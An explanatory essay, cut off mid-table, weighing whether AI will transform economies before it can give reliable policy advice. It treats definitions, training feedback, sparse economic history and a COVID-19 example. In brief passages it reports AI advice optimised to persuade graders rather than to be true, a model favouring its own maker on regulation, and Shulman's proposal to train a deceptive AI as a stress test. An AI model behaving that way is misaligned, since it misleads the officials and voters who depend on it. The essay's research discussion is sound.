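# Will AI transform the economy before it can give reliable policy advice?

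## The two milestones and what would count as reaching them

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change economies and institutions on a large scale before governments can rely on it for advice about how to tax, regulate or respond to a pandemic. Governments would then have to make some of their hardest decisions, including decisions about AI itself, without AI advice they can trust. People disagree about which will come first, partly because they mean different things by "transform" and "reliable".

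Suppose a finance ministry sees firms quickly automating office work and wage tax revenue falling. By the next budget, ministers must decide whether to pay for retraining, tax the computing power AI systems use, or give every adult a basic income. They ask an AI system and get a fluent, well-organised answer within a minute, but they cannot tell from the answer alone whether to act on it.

An AI adviser would be competing with human experts, who would not give them a settled answer either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) summarises a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. The survey covered six policies. Help with retraining had the support of 71.8% of the economists, who split almost evenly on a universal basic income,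 with 37.4% for and 38.2% against. A job guarantee had the support of 57.1% of the public and 13.7% of the economists.

### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy and institutions are comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky (2016), writing for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early version of this definition, which required a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The foundation later had to explain how high this bar was, because most readers took it to mean something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of popular writing. On the six measures of human empowerment and well-being that the foundation charted, the Industrial Revolution brought a much larger change than the Black Death or the two world wars.

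Karnofsky also offered a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of several ways. It might do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It might be able to do, unaided and at similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016. Or AI-based surveillance or weapons might drive the transition themselves. The tests for science and jobs concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone has put it to work.

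Economists tend to prefer measurable yardsticks, and Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) collected several in *The Economics of Transformative AI*. One is AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. They point out that this yardstick is flawed because the list of human tasks changes as machines take some of them over, and machines have probably long been able to do more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. A more demanding yardstick is AI that could replace any remote worker. A third is growth in total output of at least 30% a year, which is roughly ten times the industrial-age average and would double an economy in under three years.

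The version published a year later, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), uses a productivity threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) must grow at least 3 to 5 times as fast as its historical average. In the United States it grew around 2% a year in the decades after the Second World War, so on that baseline the threshold would be 6 to 10% a year.

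The same world can meet one of these yardsticks and fail another. The survey's "rapid" scenario for 2030 is a good example. In the working paper behind the survey, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) describe it as a world where AI surpasses humans in most cognitive and physical tasks, and is as cheap and reliable as people are. They told respondents that the scenario covered only capabilities, since regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing firms could delay its use. Economists' median forecast for annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) was 3.5% assuming this scenario, and 2.5% without that assumption. Under the scenario, they also expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force by 2050, down from about 62% now.

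| Yardstick | What it requires | Does the rapid scenario meet it, on the economists' forecasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, in Karnofsky | AI able to do the work of most full-time jobs of 2016 at similar cost | Probably |
| Productivity, in Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Growth at least 3 to 5 times the historical average | No |
| Total output, in Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Growth of at least 30% a year | No, by a wide margin |

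Someone who defines transformative AI by its effect on jobs could therefore say it arrived in 2030, while someone who defines it by GDP could still be waiting decades later. If AI advice became reliable in between, they would disagree about which milestone came first, and both would be right by their own definitions. According to a variance analysis in the working paper, experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they expect highly capable AI to have different effects on it, and less because they expect such AI at different times.

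*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) offers one explanation of how AI can become more capable without economic growth speeding up. As long as some essential tasks still need human thought, the scarcity of that thought limits how much AI can add to output. Growth is likely to speed up once production no longer depends on human thought. AI meets the paper's definition of transformative only at that point, so automating nine tenths of the essential tasks would not be enough.

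Institutions can also change without much effect on growth figures. Cheap mass surveillance, for example, might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments and leave GDP roughly where it was. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) compared four published definitions of transformative AI, found all of them ambiguous, and proposed separate levels of transformation. Nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy but little else, electricity spread through the whole economy, and farming and industry changed the nature of civilisation. They argue that in each case nobody could in practice reverse the change, however motivated.

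The milestones are also hard to date because a transformation may be largely settled before most of it happens. Open Philanthropy remarks that the eventual impact of the Industrial Revolution may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, before most of it had occurred. If AI follows that course, the most important decisions will come before growth shows up in the statistics, and advice that arrives with the growth will be too late for them. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord chooses a threshold with planning in mind: changes on the scale of AI able to take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, half of all people permanently unemployable, or technological progress at twice its present rate. Ord accepts that this threshold is vague but thinks it is useful anyway. Hikers who see a cloud on the mountain ahead can rope themselves together before they reach it, even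 if they can't tell exactly where it begins.

### Reliable policy advice

Policy advice is reliable if it is accurate, states its uncertainty correctly and does not change with irrelevant wording, and if people other than the adviser can show that it meets these conditions. For example, a mayor who asks whether a road charge would "cut congestion" should get the same estimate of its effect on traffic as one who asks whether it would "punish commuters".

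Accuracy is harder to define, because a policy question usually contains several questions, and a correct answer means something different for each. Filgueiras, in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, describes policy knowledge as applied, dependent on context and drawn from many disciplines. New York, for example, has charged drivers to enter the business district of Manhattan since January 2025, at $9 for a car during the day and evening. Someone advising a city on whether to introduce such a charge has to deal with present facts, the causal effect of the charge, events that could alter it, and how to weigh gains and losses to different people.

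**Present facts** include how many vehicles enter the centre and how fast they move. An answer is correct if it matches the measurements, but someone still has to choose which measurements to use. *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), a review of the New York scheme by the data blog SparkyData, reported that the city's speed indicator for yellow taxis had fallen while the state's before-and-after figures had risen.

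The **causal effect** is the difference between what happens with the charge and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe New York in 2025 without the charge, so researchers have to estimate what traffic there would have been like. In *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026) did this using speeds from anonymised Google Maps trips, with other large American cities as a comparison. They estimate that the charge raised speeds inside the zone by 11%, with little effect on air quality, consumer spending or the number of pedestrians.

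Taxis can get slower even if that finding is correct. Suppose speeds would have dropped from 10 miles an hour to 8.8 without the charge. An 11% gain would raise them to about 9.8, which is still slower than before. An adviser who looked only at the trend would report that the charge had failed.

A correct answer here is an estimate close to the true effect, with a realistic margin of error. Such an estimate would have been hard to give before the charge began, because theory does not settle whether pricing some roads pushes traffic onto others or reduces it everywhere. Cook and colleagues found that speeds also rose outside the zone. An adviser who had promised cleaner air would have done worse. Spangler (2026), in *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality*, reports that almost none of the pollution changes the city measured were statistically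 significant, meaning large enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence.

A city that spends congestion-pricing revenue in advance needs to know how likely attempts to end the charge are to succeed. Law360's *2nd Circ. Rejects Bid To End NYC's Congestion Pricing* reports that a federal appeals court rejected a case in which two suburban counties challenged the New York tolls as discriminatory. The federal government has also tried repeatedly to end the scheme, and Streetsblog USA's *Congestion Pricing Archives* cover the latest attempt. The correct answer for the city is a well-founded probability, and a single outcome is little evidence of whether the adviser gave one.

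Some drivers pay the $9 charge, and many others, who never enter the zone, save a little time. Cook and colleagues find that these small savings dominate the total effect on drivers, because trips that are not charged vastly outnumber those that are. The Public Policy Institute (2025), summarising an earlier version of their study, reports that speeds rose most for the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods, where median household income averages about $44,500. Even the list of gains is open to dispute. *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) found that ambulances reached patients faster, a benefit that cost-benefit analyses of such charges had left out. An adviser can be right or wrong about who gains, who loses and by how much. Measurement can't settle how much a dollar lost by a commuter should count against a minute saved by somebody else, because people's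 values differ, but the adviser can still set out which weightings favour the charge.

### Calibration and chains of judgement

An adviser who gives a lawsuit a 70% chance of failing may not have made a mistake if it succeeds. Evaluators can check whether the adviser is well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so those given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This check requires many forecasts because a perfectly calibrated adviser who makes 20 separate forecasts at 70% will usually see between 10 and 18 come true, and many badly calibrated advisers would also fall in that range.

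Calibration applies to ranges as well. In the rapid scenario, the economists' 80% interval for annual GDP growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%. If they are well calibrated, about eight in ten such intervals will contain the true value. But an economy takes 70 years to double at 1% growth and ten years at 7%, so a finance ministry could do little with this range even if the calibration were perfect. Good advice also has to be informative, which is why forecasters use measures that penalise vagueness as well as error, such as the Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome).

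Policy advice also strings judgements together. The ministry in the opening example needs to know how fast AI will improve, how quickly firms will adopt it, how many jobs that will cost, what retraining would do for the people who lose them, and what the programme would cost. Suppose an adviser gets each of these right 90% of the time, and suppose the errors are independent. The chance that all five are right is

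0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59,

or 59%. To be right on all five 90% of the time, the adviser would need about 98% on each.

Independence is a strong assumption. If one mistaken belief causes all the errors, they occur together and all five judgements are right 90% of the time. If no two errors ever coincide, all five are right 50% of the time. Some chains can also lead to good policy despite an error. Retraining might be worth paying for whether automation eliminates one million jobs or three million, and a government that monitors the results can correct a bad step. The same calculation applies to human advisers, who face the same chains.

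The COVID-19 pandemic involved a long chain of decisions of this kind. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman goes through them, from noticing the first patients in Wuhan to containing the outbreak, releasing tests, buying vaccines before anyone knew they worked, and closing schools. Shulman thinks trustworthy AI advice would have improved the decision at each point. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raises the concerns that some of these things may be unknowable without experiments, however clever the adviser, and that politicians may not want the true answer.

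### As good as people, better, or shown to be better

Someone who expects good AI advice soon may mean that AI will match today's human advisers. That standard is loose, because human advisers range from a panel of leading economists to the staff of a small town hall. Meeting it would still be useful, because a town hall could then consult something like the panel at any hour for very little money.

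Beating human advisers is a higher threshold, and it is the relevant one if AI brings problems that the best people handle badly. AI could pass either threshold without anyone knowing. Shulman gives the example of an official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI, the company that makes it, and gets an answer that favours OpenAI. The answer might be correct, but the official would still have good reason to doubt it. Showing that an AI adviser is better than the human ones takes evidence that sceptical outsiders can examine, and policy advice is reliable in the full sense only if that evidence exists.

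Which milestone comes first depends as much on the threshold for reliable advice as on the definition of transformative AI. Transformation probably comes first if it is measured by jobs and AI advice must be proven better than that of human advisers. If transformation instead requires growth of 30% a year and AI need only match human advisers, reliable advice is much closer.

Some people expect transformation to come first under most reasonable definitions, because AI improves fastest where a machine can score its work immediately, which is rarely possible for policy questions. Others expect good advice in time to help, because they think an AI able to transform an economy would need much of the same understanding as a good adviser. A more sceptical group thinks that AI will change the world more slowly than the question implies, and that neither humans nor machines can answer policy questions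 as well as it implies.

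## The case that transformation comes first

People who expect transformation to come first mostly reason from the way AI systems learn. Lukas Finnveden raised the question of order in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), a list of projects that could help people reach accurate beliefs on important issues. A common reason for leaving hard questions about AI until later is that better AI will help answer them. Finnveden points out that this only works if the help arrives in time. It is unclear whether AI will be able to analyse these problems before it gains the abilities that cause them, so Finnveden wants people to speed up the helpful abilities.

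Finnveden also gives a reason to expect the worse order, in which AI can create dangerous technology before it can work out good policy for it. Current AI methods benefit a lot from feedback, and creating such technology plausibly comes with better feedback than working out the policy. An engineer who designs a new military drone finds out within days whether it flies, while a diplomat who drafts a treaty on drones may wait twenty years and still not know whether it prevented a war.

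Finnveden calls this plausible and claims no more. Other writers have supplied the rest of what is now a fairly complete argument, which has five premises:

1. Training improves AI most on checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose results someone can score quickly, cheaply and objectively.
2. Much of the work that could transform an economy is checkable, such as writing software. Most policy questions are not, because results come late, there are few of them, and nobody can rerun history.
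3. Companies put most of their effort into coding and research.
4. AI needs only some abilities to transform an economy or its institutions, whereas a good adviser needs sound judgement across many subjects.
5. Skill that AI gains on checkable tasks does not carry over well to questions nobody can check.

If all five are true, AI will probably transform economies and institutions before it can give reliable policy advice.

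### What training rewards

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to produce more attempts like the high-scoring ones. For a programming task, the grader can be a set of automatic tests that run in seconds and give the same result no matter who runs them. The tests supply ground truth, a correct answer to score an output against. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026) attributes the strength of AI coding agents partly to good access to ground truth.

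If the task is instead to advise the finance ministry on worker retraining, the model can write a thousand recommendations as easily as a thousand programs, but no automatic test will show which would work. The developer could wait for a government to try one, but by then the model would be obsolete. If people grade the recommendations instead, the model learns to write what graders like. Forethought sees this as a serious danger in conceptual research, where people are poor judges of whether an explanation has clarified something or merely feels satisfying. Training on their approval could easily produce answers that are persuasive rather than true.

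Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes the same problem in general terms. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But trial and error can't help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. Christiano also notes that reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and that reducing a person's feeling of uncertainty is easier to measure than increasing their knowledge. The last comparison applies to advisers, since a minister may feel more certain after a briefing without knowing more.

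Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency, because it can search through far more strategies for reaching a measurable goal than people can. For a while, people will notice when a measure stops reflecting what they care about, and will correct it. As the systems grow more complex, noticing and correcting these failures will become too hard for unaided human reasoning. Legislation might then be optimised to look as though it solves problems, partly by making the real problems harder for voters to see. In that case, good advice would arrive late, and AI would also have weakened people's ability to recognise it.

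Christiano was describing what failure would look like if it happened. In the discussion under the essay, Christiano's median expectation is that people will get AI systems to do what their users intend well enough to avoid catastrophe. Carl Shulman replied that the halfway condition, in which measurable goals slowly crowd out the others, would not last. Shulman argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build more trustworthy AI and to undo damage such as the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on Facebook, while people who could no longer undo such damage would go on to lose nearly all control. If Shulman is right, Christiano's mechanism gives more reason to expect a short or permanent gap between the two milestones than a gap of several decades.

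### One history to learn from

The longer a forecast takes to check, the less data there is for training AI to make forecasts like it. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden divides forecasts by how far ahead they look. AI systems can write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, answer them, and mark the answers a day later, so training data is plentiful. For events one to twelve months away there is less data, though perhaps enough to learn which styles of reasoning work. For events more than a year away, Finnveden expects no ground truth to train on, so developers would have to rely on human feedback. Many of the effects a finance ministry cares about take more than a year to appear. A retraining course might last a year, and its effect on earnings might take several more to show.

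Testing models on past policies, whose results are already known, only partly avoids the delay. Developers can't tell whether a model that has read about the 2008 financial crisis would have predicted it. They could instead train a model only on text from before 2002 and score its predictions about later years, but Shulman explains in the July 2024 80,000 Hours interview why this yields less than it seems to. Once training has corrected the model's answer about a recession in 2008, the model has also learned something about unemployment and health in those years, so its later answers are no longer real predictions. A developer may have thousands of questions about the period and use up most of their value after a few.

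Even keeping later facts out is hard. Finnveden notes that news sites update old articles, so a page with an early date can reveal what happened afterwards. Halawi and colleagues, who built a forecasting system from language models, dealt with this by using only a few websites with dependable dates, which excluded most of the web.

AI systems also have only one economic history to learn from. A program that learns the board game Go can play millions of games, each with a clear winner. Shulman contrasts this with macroeconomics, where the data sets are small and trade ties the world's economies together. To learn about economies the way a program learns Go, an AI system would need to observe billions of planets with different economies and circumstances.

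The world does have about 200 countries, which sounds like a reasonable sample. How much they can teach depends on how closely their fortunes move together. Suppose a researcher averages some outcome over *n* countries, that the outcome varies equally in each, with variance σ², and that every pair of countries has the same correlation *r*. The variance of the average is then

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

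If the researcher had *m* fully independent countries instead, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent countries that would be equally informative:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 200 countries and a correlation of 0.3, this is 200 / 60.7, or about 3.3. The figures here and in the table are illustrative, since real correlations differ between outcomes.

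| Correlation between countries | Effective sample size of 200 countries | Effective sample size of a million countries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 67 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Adding more countries soon stops helping. The effective sample size never exceeds 1/*r*, however large *n* becomes, so at a correlation of 0.3 a million countries would provide hardly more information than 200 countries would.

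The formula applies to averages, and it makes some policy questions look harder than they are. Suppose a random half of the 200 countries adopts a new tax. A shock that hits every country equally moves both halves by the same amount, so it drops out when researchers compare them. Cook and colleagues made a similar comparison between New York and other American cities to estimate the effect of New York's congestion charge. Governments rarely adopt policies at random, but having one shared history is still a smaller obstacle to studying a tax that only some places adopt than to studying transformative AI, which would reach every country at once and leave no unaffected economy for comparison.

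The shortage doesn't extend to everything a government wants to know. Shulman observes that the lives of a million workers over the next year are largely independent of one another, so predictions about them provide many separate training signals. AI might therefore become very good at predicting which laid-off clerks will find new work while remaining weak at predicting what happens when a whole economy lays off its clerks in the same two years. Shulman also expects that highly intelligent reasoners without political bias would beat today's macroeconomic forecasters by a lot, though they would do much worse than if they had other planets to study.

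### Commercial effort and the range of abilities

AI companies have strong reasons to work on coding. Customers can see whether the software runs, and a model that writes good code also speeds up the company's own research. Good advice is harder to sell, because a customer who can't distinguish it from bad advice has little reason to pay more for it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, says most business applications of AI he has heard about don't focus on the quality of people's beliefs. In April 2026, Forethought was confident that developers could already use existing models to build several very useful tools for better reasoning, and that nobody had done so.

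Demand for accurate judgement has been modest even where it is easy to provide. Finnveden asks why most organisations have not adopted forecasting methods that work, such as attaching probabilities to important questions and keeping score. Finnveden guesses that the methods help, but not enough for newcomers who use them to beat experienced professionals who don't, and that professions are slow to change their habits. Finnveden thinks AI forecasting will spread more easily because AI developers already measure performance in numbers. Finnveden can imagine leading AI companies either working steadily on forecasting and strategic analysis or devoting their systems almost entirely to technical research.

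Commercial neglect is the easiest premise to overturn, because a government or a rich foundation could pay for the missing work. The work may also become much cheaper as AI systems take over more of the research and engineering. Forethought expects that anyone willing to spend enough on computing power will eventually be able to build strong tools quickly. Checking is harder to make cheap, because human judgement becomes more expensive relative to everything else as machines take over the rest of the process. Developers can use AI graders instead, but then they need to know whether those graders' mistakes will shrink or grow as later systems learn from them. Funding could therefore end the neglect within a year or two without easing the shortage of ground truth.

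The premise about the range of abilities is that AI needs a wider range to give reliable policy advice than to transform the economy. Any one of the routes in Karnofsky's definition, such as doing most jobs, would be enough for a transformation. But an AI adviser on automation has to understand technology, labour markets, public finance and politics, because a bad mistake about any one of them can spoil the recommendation.

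Suppose, for illustration, that each of three abilities has a 30% chance of arriving by some date, independently of the others. The chance that at least one arrives is then 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, while the chance that all three arrive is 0.3³, or about 3%. In practice, the same advances in AI would probably drive all three, which narrows the gap. If they always arrived together, both chances would be 30%.

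Finnveden's comparison of "building" with "understanding" supports the same conclusion. Besides having better feedback, people who build technology can more often rely on precise mathematical models, and they can divide the work into specialised parts. Forecasting and policy analysis depend more on combining messy evidence from many disciplines. They are also more political, so analysts have to correct for bias in the evidence and in the people who grade the answers. Finnveden accepts that these differences have exceptions but thinks they hold often enough to matter.

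Some definitions of transformative AI weaken the premise considerably. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* uses a definition that requires AI to handle every essential task, presumably including the judgement of managers and planners. Such a system would have much of what an adviser needs. The premise best fits transformations that a few abilities could cause, such as the loss of most office jobs or a sharp change in the balance of military power.

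### Questions without a test

Some policy decisions depend on questions that no amount of data would settle. Finnveden gives the example of deciding which digital minds, if any, deserve moral consideration. A government that gets this wrong might give legal rights and resources to machines that feel nothing, or allow the mistreatment of machines that suffer.

Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical side of AI safety, thinks AI may be especially bad at such questions. Dai's *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares them to hands, which image generators then had trouble drawing. The generators produced convincing pictures of people with six fingers or two thumbs on one hand. Hands take many poses, pictures often hide part of them, and most hands in the training images were small and blurred. But the problem was never fundamentally difficult, because anyone can spot a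 bad hand, anatomy is well understood, and a developer who needs more examples can take photographs.

Philosophy has the same difficulties but lacks the remedies. Good examples are scarce and can't be produced quickly, much of the text labeled "philosophy" is unhelpful, and it is hard to tell whether a model is improving. Wei Dai adds in the comments that people don't yet trust AI to do philosophy because it is so plainly bad at it, and that an AI that only seemed to improve could be more dangerous.

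Wei Dai's earlier essay *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) explains why a test is so hard to find. A proof can settle a dispute in mathematics, but a philosophical debate can go on through argument and counterargument with no fixed end. Wei Dai compares philosophical debate to a computer that may revise its printed answer any number of times. The computer may eventually print the right answer and never change it, but an observer can't tell when that has happened.

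Training a model to imitate philosophers might not help much. Wei Dai divides philosophers' work into proposing arguments, evaluating arguments, and gradually changing how they do both in response to past debate. A model could perhaps learn to evaluate arguments, but it would have few examples of proposing them to learn from, and the gradual changes happen in people's heads, so they don't appear in training data. One commenter suggested building better and better models of philosophical reasoning and trusting them once their conclusions consistently matched each other and those of careful human thinkers. Wei Dai replied that all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody has noticed and so nobody would know to test for.

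How far this delays reliable policy advice depends on the standard the advice has to meet. AI could match today's advisers without any progress in philosophy, because human advisers have not solved ethics either, and a finance ministry mostly wants to know what a tax would do. Wei Dai's argument is stronger for decisions that are new and hard to reverse, such as the legal status of AI systems, where no human expertise is good enough to serve as the benchmark.

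### Whether skill carries over

AI can learn only so much from policy questions themselves, because results arrive late, data are scarce and companies neglect the field. These limits would hardly matter if AI could learn good judgement elsewhere and apply it to policy. The argument therefore depends most on its fifth premise, that skill gained on checkable tasks does not carry over to policy.

How much skill must carry over for reliable advice to come before transformation depends on the threshold for each. Suppose, for illustration, that AI's skill on checkable tasks starts at zero and rises by one point a year, that AI transforms the economy when this skill reaches 10, and that its advice becomes reliable when its skill at giving advice reaches 8. If a fraction *k* of each point carries over to advice, and AI gets no better at advice in any other way, reliable advice arrives after 8/*k*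 years. When *k* is 0.9, it arrives after about nine years, one year before the transformation. When *k* is 0.5, it takes sixteen years, so governments spend six years in a transformed economy without it. When *k* is 0.8, both arrive after ten years. A lower standard for advice, such as matching a town hall's own staff, would reduce the carry-over required, and so would a more demanding definition of transformation.

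Shulman's point about other planets strongly supports the argument, but he also expects much of the skill needed for forecasting to carry over from other work. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes an AI programmer that has to predict whether its program will work in use and how often it will crash. Almost all productive work involves predicting the results of one's own actions, so companies that want capable agents will train much of the skill behind forecasting even if they don't intend to. Shulman thinks there is too little independent history for AI to develop its basic abilities on macroeconomic questions, but it may still be able to apply abilities it developed elsewhere. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* considers a similar possibility for philosophy, that the processes that make an AI system superintelligent might also make it philosophically competent by default.

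Defenders of the premise can point to the image models that drew hands with six fingers. These models had learned to render faces and fabric very well, but that skill did not carry over to the hands in the same picture. Hands were also rare and blurred in the training data, which weakens the example, because more or better pictures might have been all the models needed. It still shows that impressive results on most of a task are poor evidence about the rest.

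An AI system's skill can also carry over to policy questions without becoming available to people who need advice. Finnveden imagines a system that learns to predict the stock market. It might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, but its developer would see only a list of projected prices. The developer could ask it to explain what a new tax would do to investment. But training has scored only the prices, so a correct explanation would have earned the same reward as a merely plausible one.

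## The case that good advice comes in time

People who expect good advice in time usually think that the skills AI gains on checkable tasks will carry over to policy. Many also think there is more time than there seems to be. A government can act on advice long before the economy has reorganized around AI, and some of the most important decisions may come after the transformation has begun.

### One ability behind work and advice

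If Carl Shulman is right that useful agents must predict the results of their own actions, companies will train much of the skill an adviser needs anyway. He adds in the 80,000 Hours interview that developers who want to test general problem-solving will naturally ask a model to predict real data it hasn't seen. AI companies also lose business when their models invent facts, and traders will pay for forecasts of economic and political events. Shulman makes an exception for long-range forecasting, which developers would have to train and test separately.

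Test scores give this view some support, because a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at coding too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares how models rank on 15 standard tests. The median correlation is 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories.

Part of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, since newer models do better on almost any task. Shoe size and reading ability correlate among schoolchildren for the same reason, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Nearly all benchmarks also use checkable tasks, because the answers have to be scored. The correlation therefore shows that skill carries over from one checkable task to another, which is a weaker claim than Shulman needs.

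Shulman proposes a method for handling questions without known answers. Researchers would write down rules of good reasoning, such as stating a hypothesis before looking at the data, or asking whether an argument would still convince if the political parties in it swapped places. They would test which rules make AI systems more accurate on questions with known answers. Then they would train an AI system to deceive while obeying the rules, and tighten the rules until it could no longer do so. They would apply the rules to harder questions only after that.

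Science offers a precedent, because one simple rule has made some studies more reliable without anyone having to know the right answers in advance. Shulman says that only about half the studies in prestigious journals may hold up when other researchers repeat them. Studies hold up much better when the journal has agreed to publish them before anyone knows the results.

But rules that work on questions with known answers might fail on questions without them, and nobody would notice. Wei Dai raised the same problem about philosophy. The problem is less serious for a question about employment in three years, which will eventually have an answer, than for one about the moral status of machines.

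### Advice needs no factories

A minister can read a good answer from an AI system the same day it is produced. Replacing a country's drivers and builders would take longer, because companies would have to make millions of robots and find the electricity to run them, and legislators would have to rewrite the rules on safety and liability. Shulman expects some of AI's largest effects to be on the work of officials, journalists and scientists, because that work is mostly thinking.

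This delay could mean that reliable advice comes before the transformation. In the earlier illustration, where half of each gain in skill carried over to advice, AI became able to transform the economy after ten years and to give reliable advice after sixteen. If factories, firms and laws then took eight years to adapt, the transformation would come in year eighteen, two years after the advice.

Much of what could transform a society needs no factories either. Office work, surveillance and AI research all run on computers that already exist, so they could change about as quickly as advice improves. Officials also have to trust advice before they use it. In *6 Potential Misconceptions About AI Intellectuals*, Ozzie Gooen guesses that if transformative AI were five years away, developing good AI advisers and getting institutions to trust them would take perhaps three of those years. The argument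 is therefore strongest for a transformation that depends on robots and weak for one that begins with software.

### What an AI adviser could have done about COVID-19

Shulman's main example of what good advice could achieve is the COVID-19 pandemic, starting with preparations years before the first case. The 1918 flu had killed tens of millions of people, and two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had recently caused outbreaks. COVID-19 did more than $10 trillion of damage. If a pandemic that costly has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $100 billion a year, and Shulman thinks spending on that scale to prevent one would have been worthwhile. An AI adviser would have recommended a global surveillance network that could identify a new pathogen when the first patients reached hospital.

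Local officials in Wuhan had reason to play down the outbreak, since bad news could end their careers. AI advisers could have helped China's leaders piece together what was happening from local reports and forecast what an uncontrolled epidemic would do to the economy and to the Communist Party's reputation. Local officials would have had AI advisers too, and could have cited their advice to defend an early warning. While containment was still possible, the advisers could have told governments whether their contact tracing was good enough and, if not, what to change.

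In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed a faulty Covid-19 test and stopped others from using their own. An adviser the president trusted could have explained how the delay in testing would let the epidemic grow, how that would hurt the president's chances of re-election, and which decision would get a working test into use.

Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine programme, paid for mass production before trials had finished. Shulman thinks it should have spent at least ten times as much. European governments haggled over prices and, in Shulman's estimate, lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. An AI adviser would also have recommended challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, because these could have made vaccines available months earlier. It would have warned of likely obstacles, such as the need to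 prepare a suitable strain of the virus and regulators taking the weekend off when they could have decided three days sooner.

Shulman told this story in 2024, after the vaccines had worked. An adviser in early 2020 would not have known that they would work, but didn't need to know this to give good advice. Suppose each extra dollar spent early saves $10 if the vaccine works and nothing if it fails. The spending then pays off on average as long as the vaccine has more than a 10% chance of working.

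Shulman gives several reasons why leaders might have listened. They could have used AI systems that their own allies had built or audited. They also wanted results that voters would like, and in this case those were often the right ones. Donald Trump, for example, wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election, and a faster vaccine was also better policy. Finally, an official who bought a vaccine that failed would have looked less foolish if the public knew that a trusted AI system had recommended the purchase, while one who ignored the advice would have looked worse if things then went wrong.

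### Wiblin's objections

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, doubts that more intelligence would have helped so much, because some things may be unknowable without experiments. Shulman replies that some people predict such things better than others, so they must be partly knowable in advance. People who understood the new mRNA vaccines expected them to arrive much faster than earlier ones, while many others assumed that trials would be as slow as in the past.

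The reply shows that an AI adviser could have matched the best-informed people of 2020, but not that it could have known much more than they did. For example, researchers had to measure how often people without symptoms spread the virus, though a good adviser could have told them to do so sooner.

Wiblin also objects that politics is about power, so if a fast vaccine helped the president, the opposition might have asked its own AI advisers how to delay it. Shulman answers that most people would find this horrifying, and that sabotage only works when voters blame the wrong side. If even 5% of voters used honest AI to work out who was responsible and voted accordingly, sabotage would become a bad strategy. But to assign blame, the AI would have to estimate what would have happened under different decisions, which is one of the hardest tasks for any adviser. Shulman better explains why a leader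 in power would want good advice than why rivals would stop working against it.

### Better than the advice leaders get now

The COVID-19 example mostly requires an adviser as good as the best experts of the time, available to everyone who had to make decisions. Gooen, who builds tools for forecasting and decision analysis, thinks this is easier than people assume. Gooen uses the term "AI intellectual" for software that can do the strategic analysis people now expect from consultants, think tanks and commentators. The writers and forecasters most trusted in Gooen's own community rely on careful analysis of public information, which AI systems can also do. Senior executives' strategic work is easier to match than it appears, because most of them spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy and got their jobs through many other skills.

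Gooen also thinks critics exaggerate how much AI depends on checkable tasks. Coding models have improved at writing clear documentation and maintainable code, though no simple test can score either. Developers can test strategic judgement indirectly, by having a model play complex strategy games or predict what particular experts would conclude after long reflection.

In the discussion under the essay, Gooen suggests a way to score advice that nobody can check yet. An AI system recommends a strategy today, and everyone agrees that the most trusted AI evaluator available in ten years will grade it. Human or AI forecasters then predict the grade. A government could use the prediction immediately, though it would still be relying on the future evaluator to be trustworthy.

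An adviser can also beat existing ones without knowing more than they do. Shulman imagines a disputed claim that has a 70% chance of being true on the evidence. One party acts as if it were certain, and the other as if it were impossible. If 70% is right, the expected Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

| Stated probability | Calculation | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² | 0.21 |
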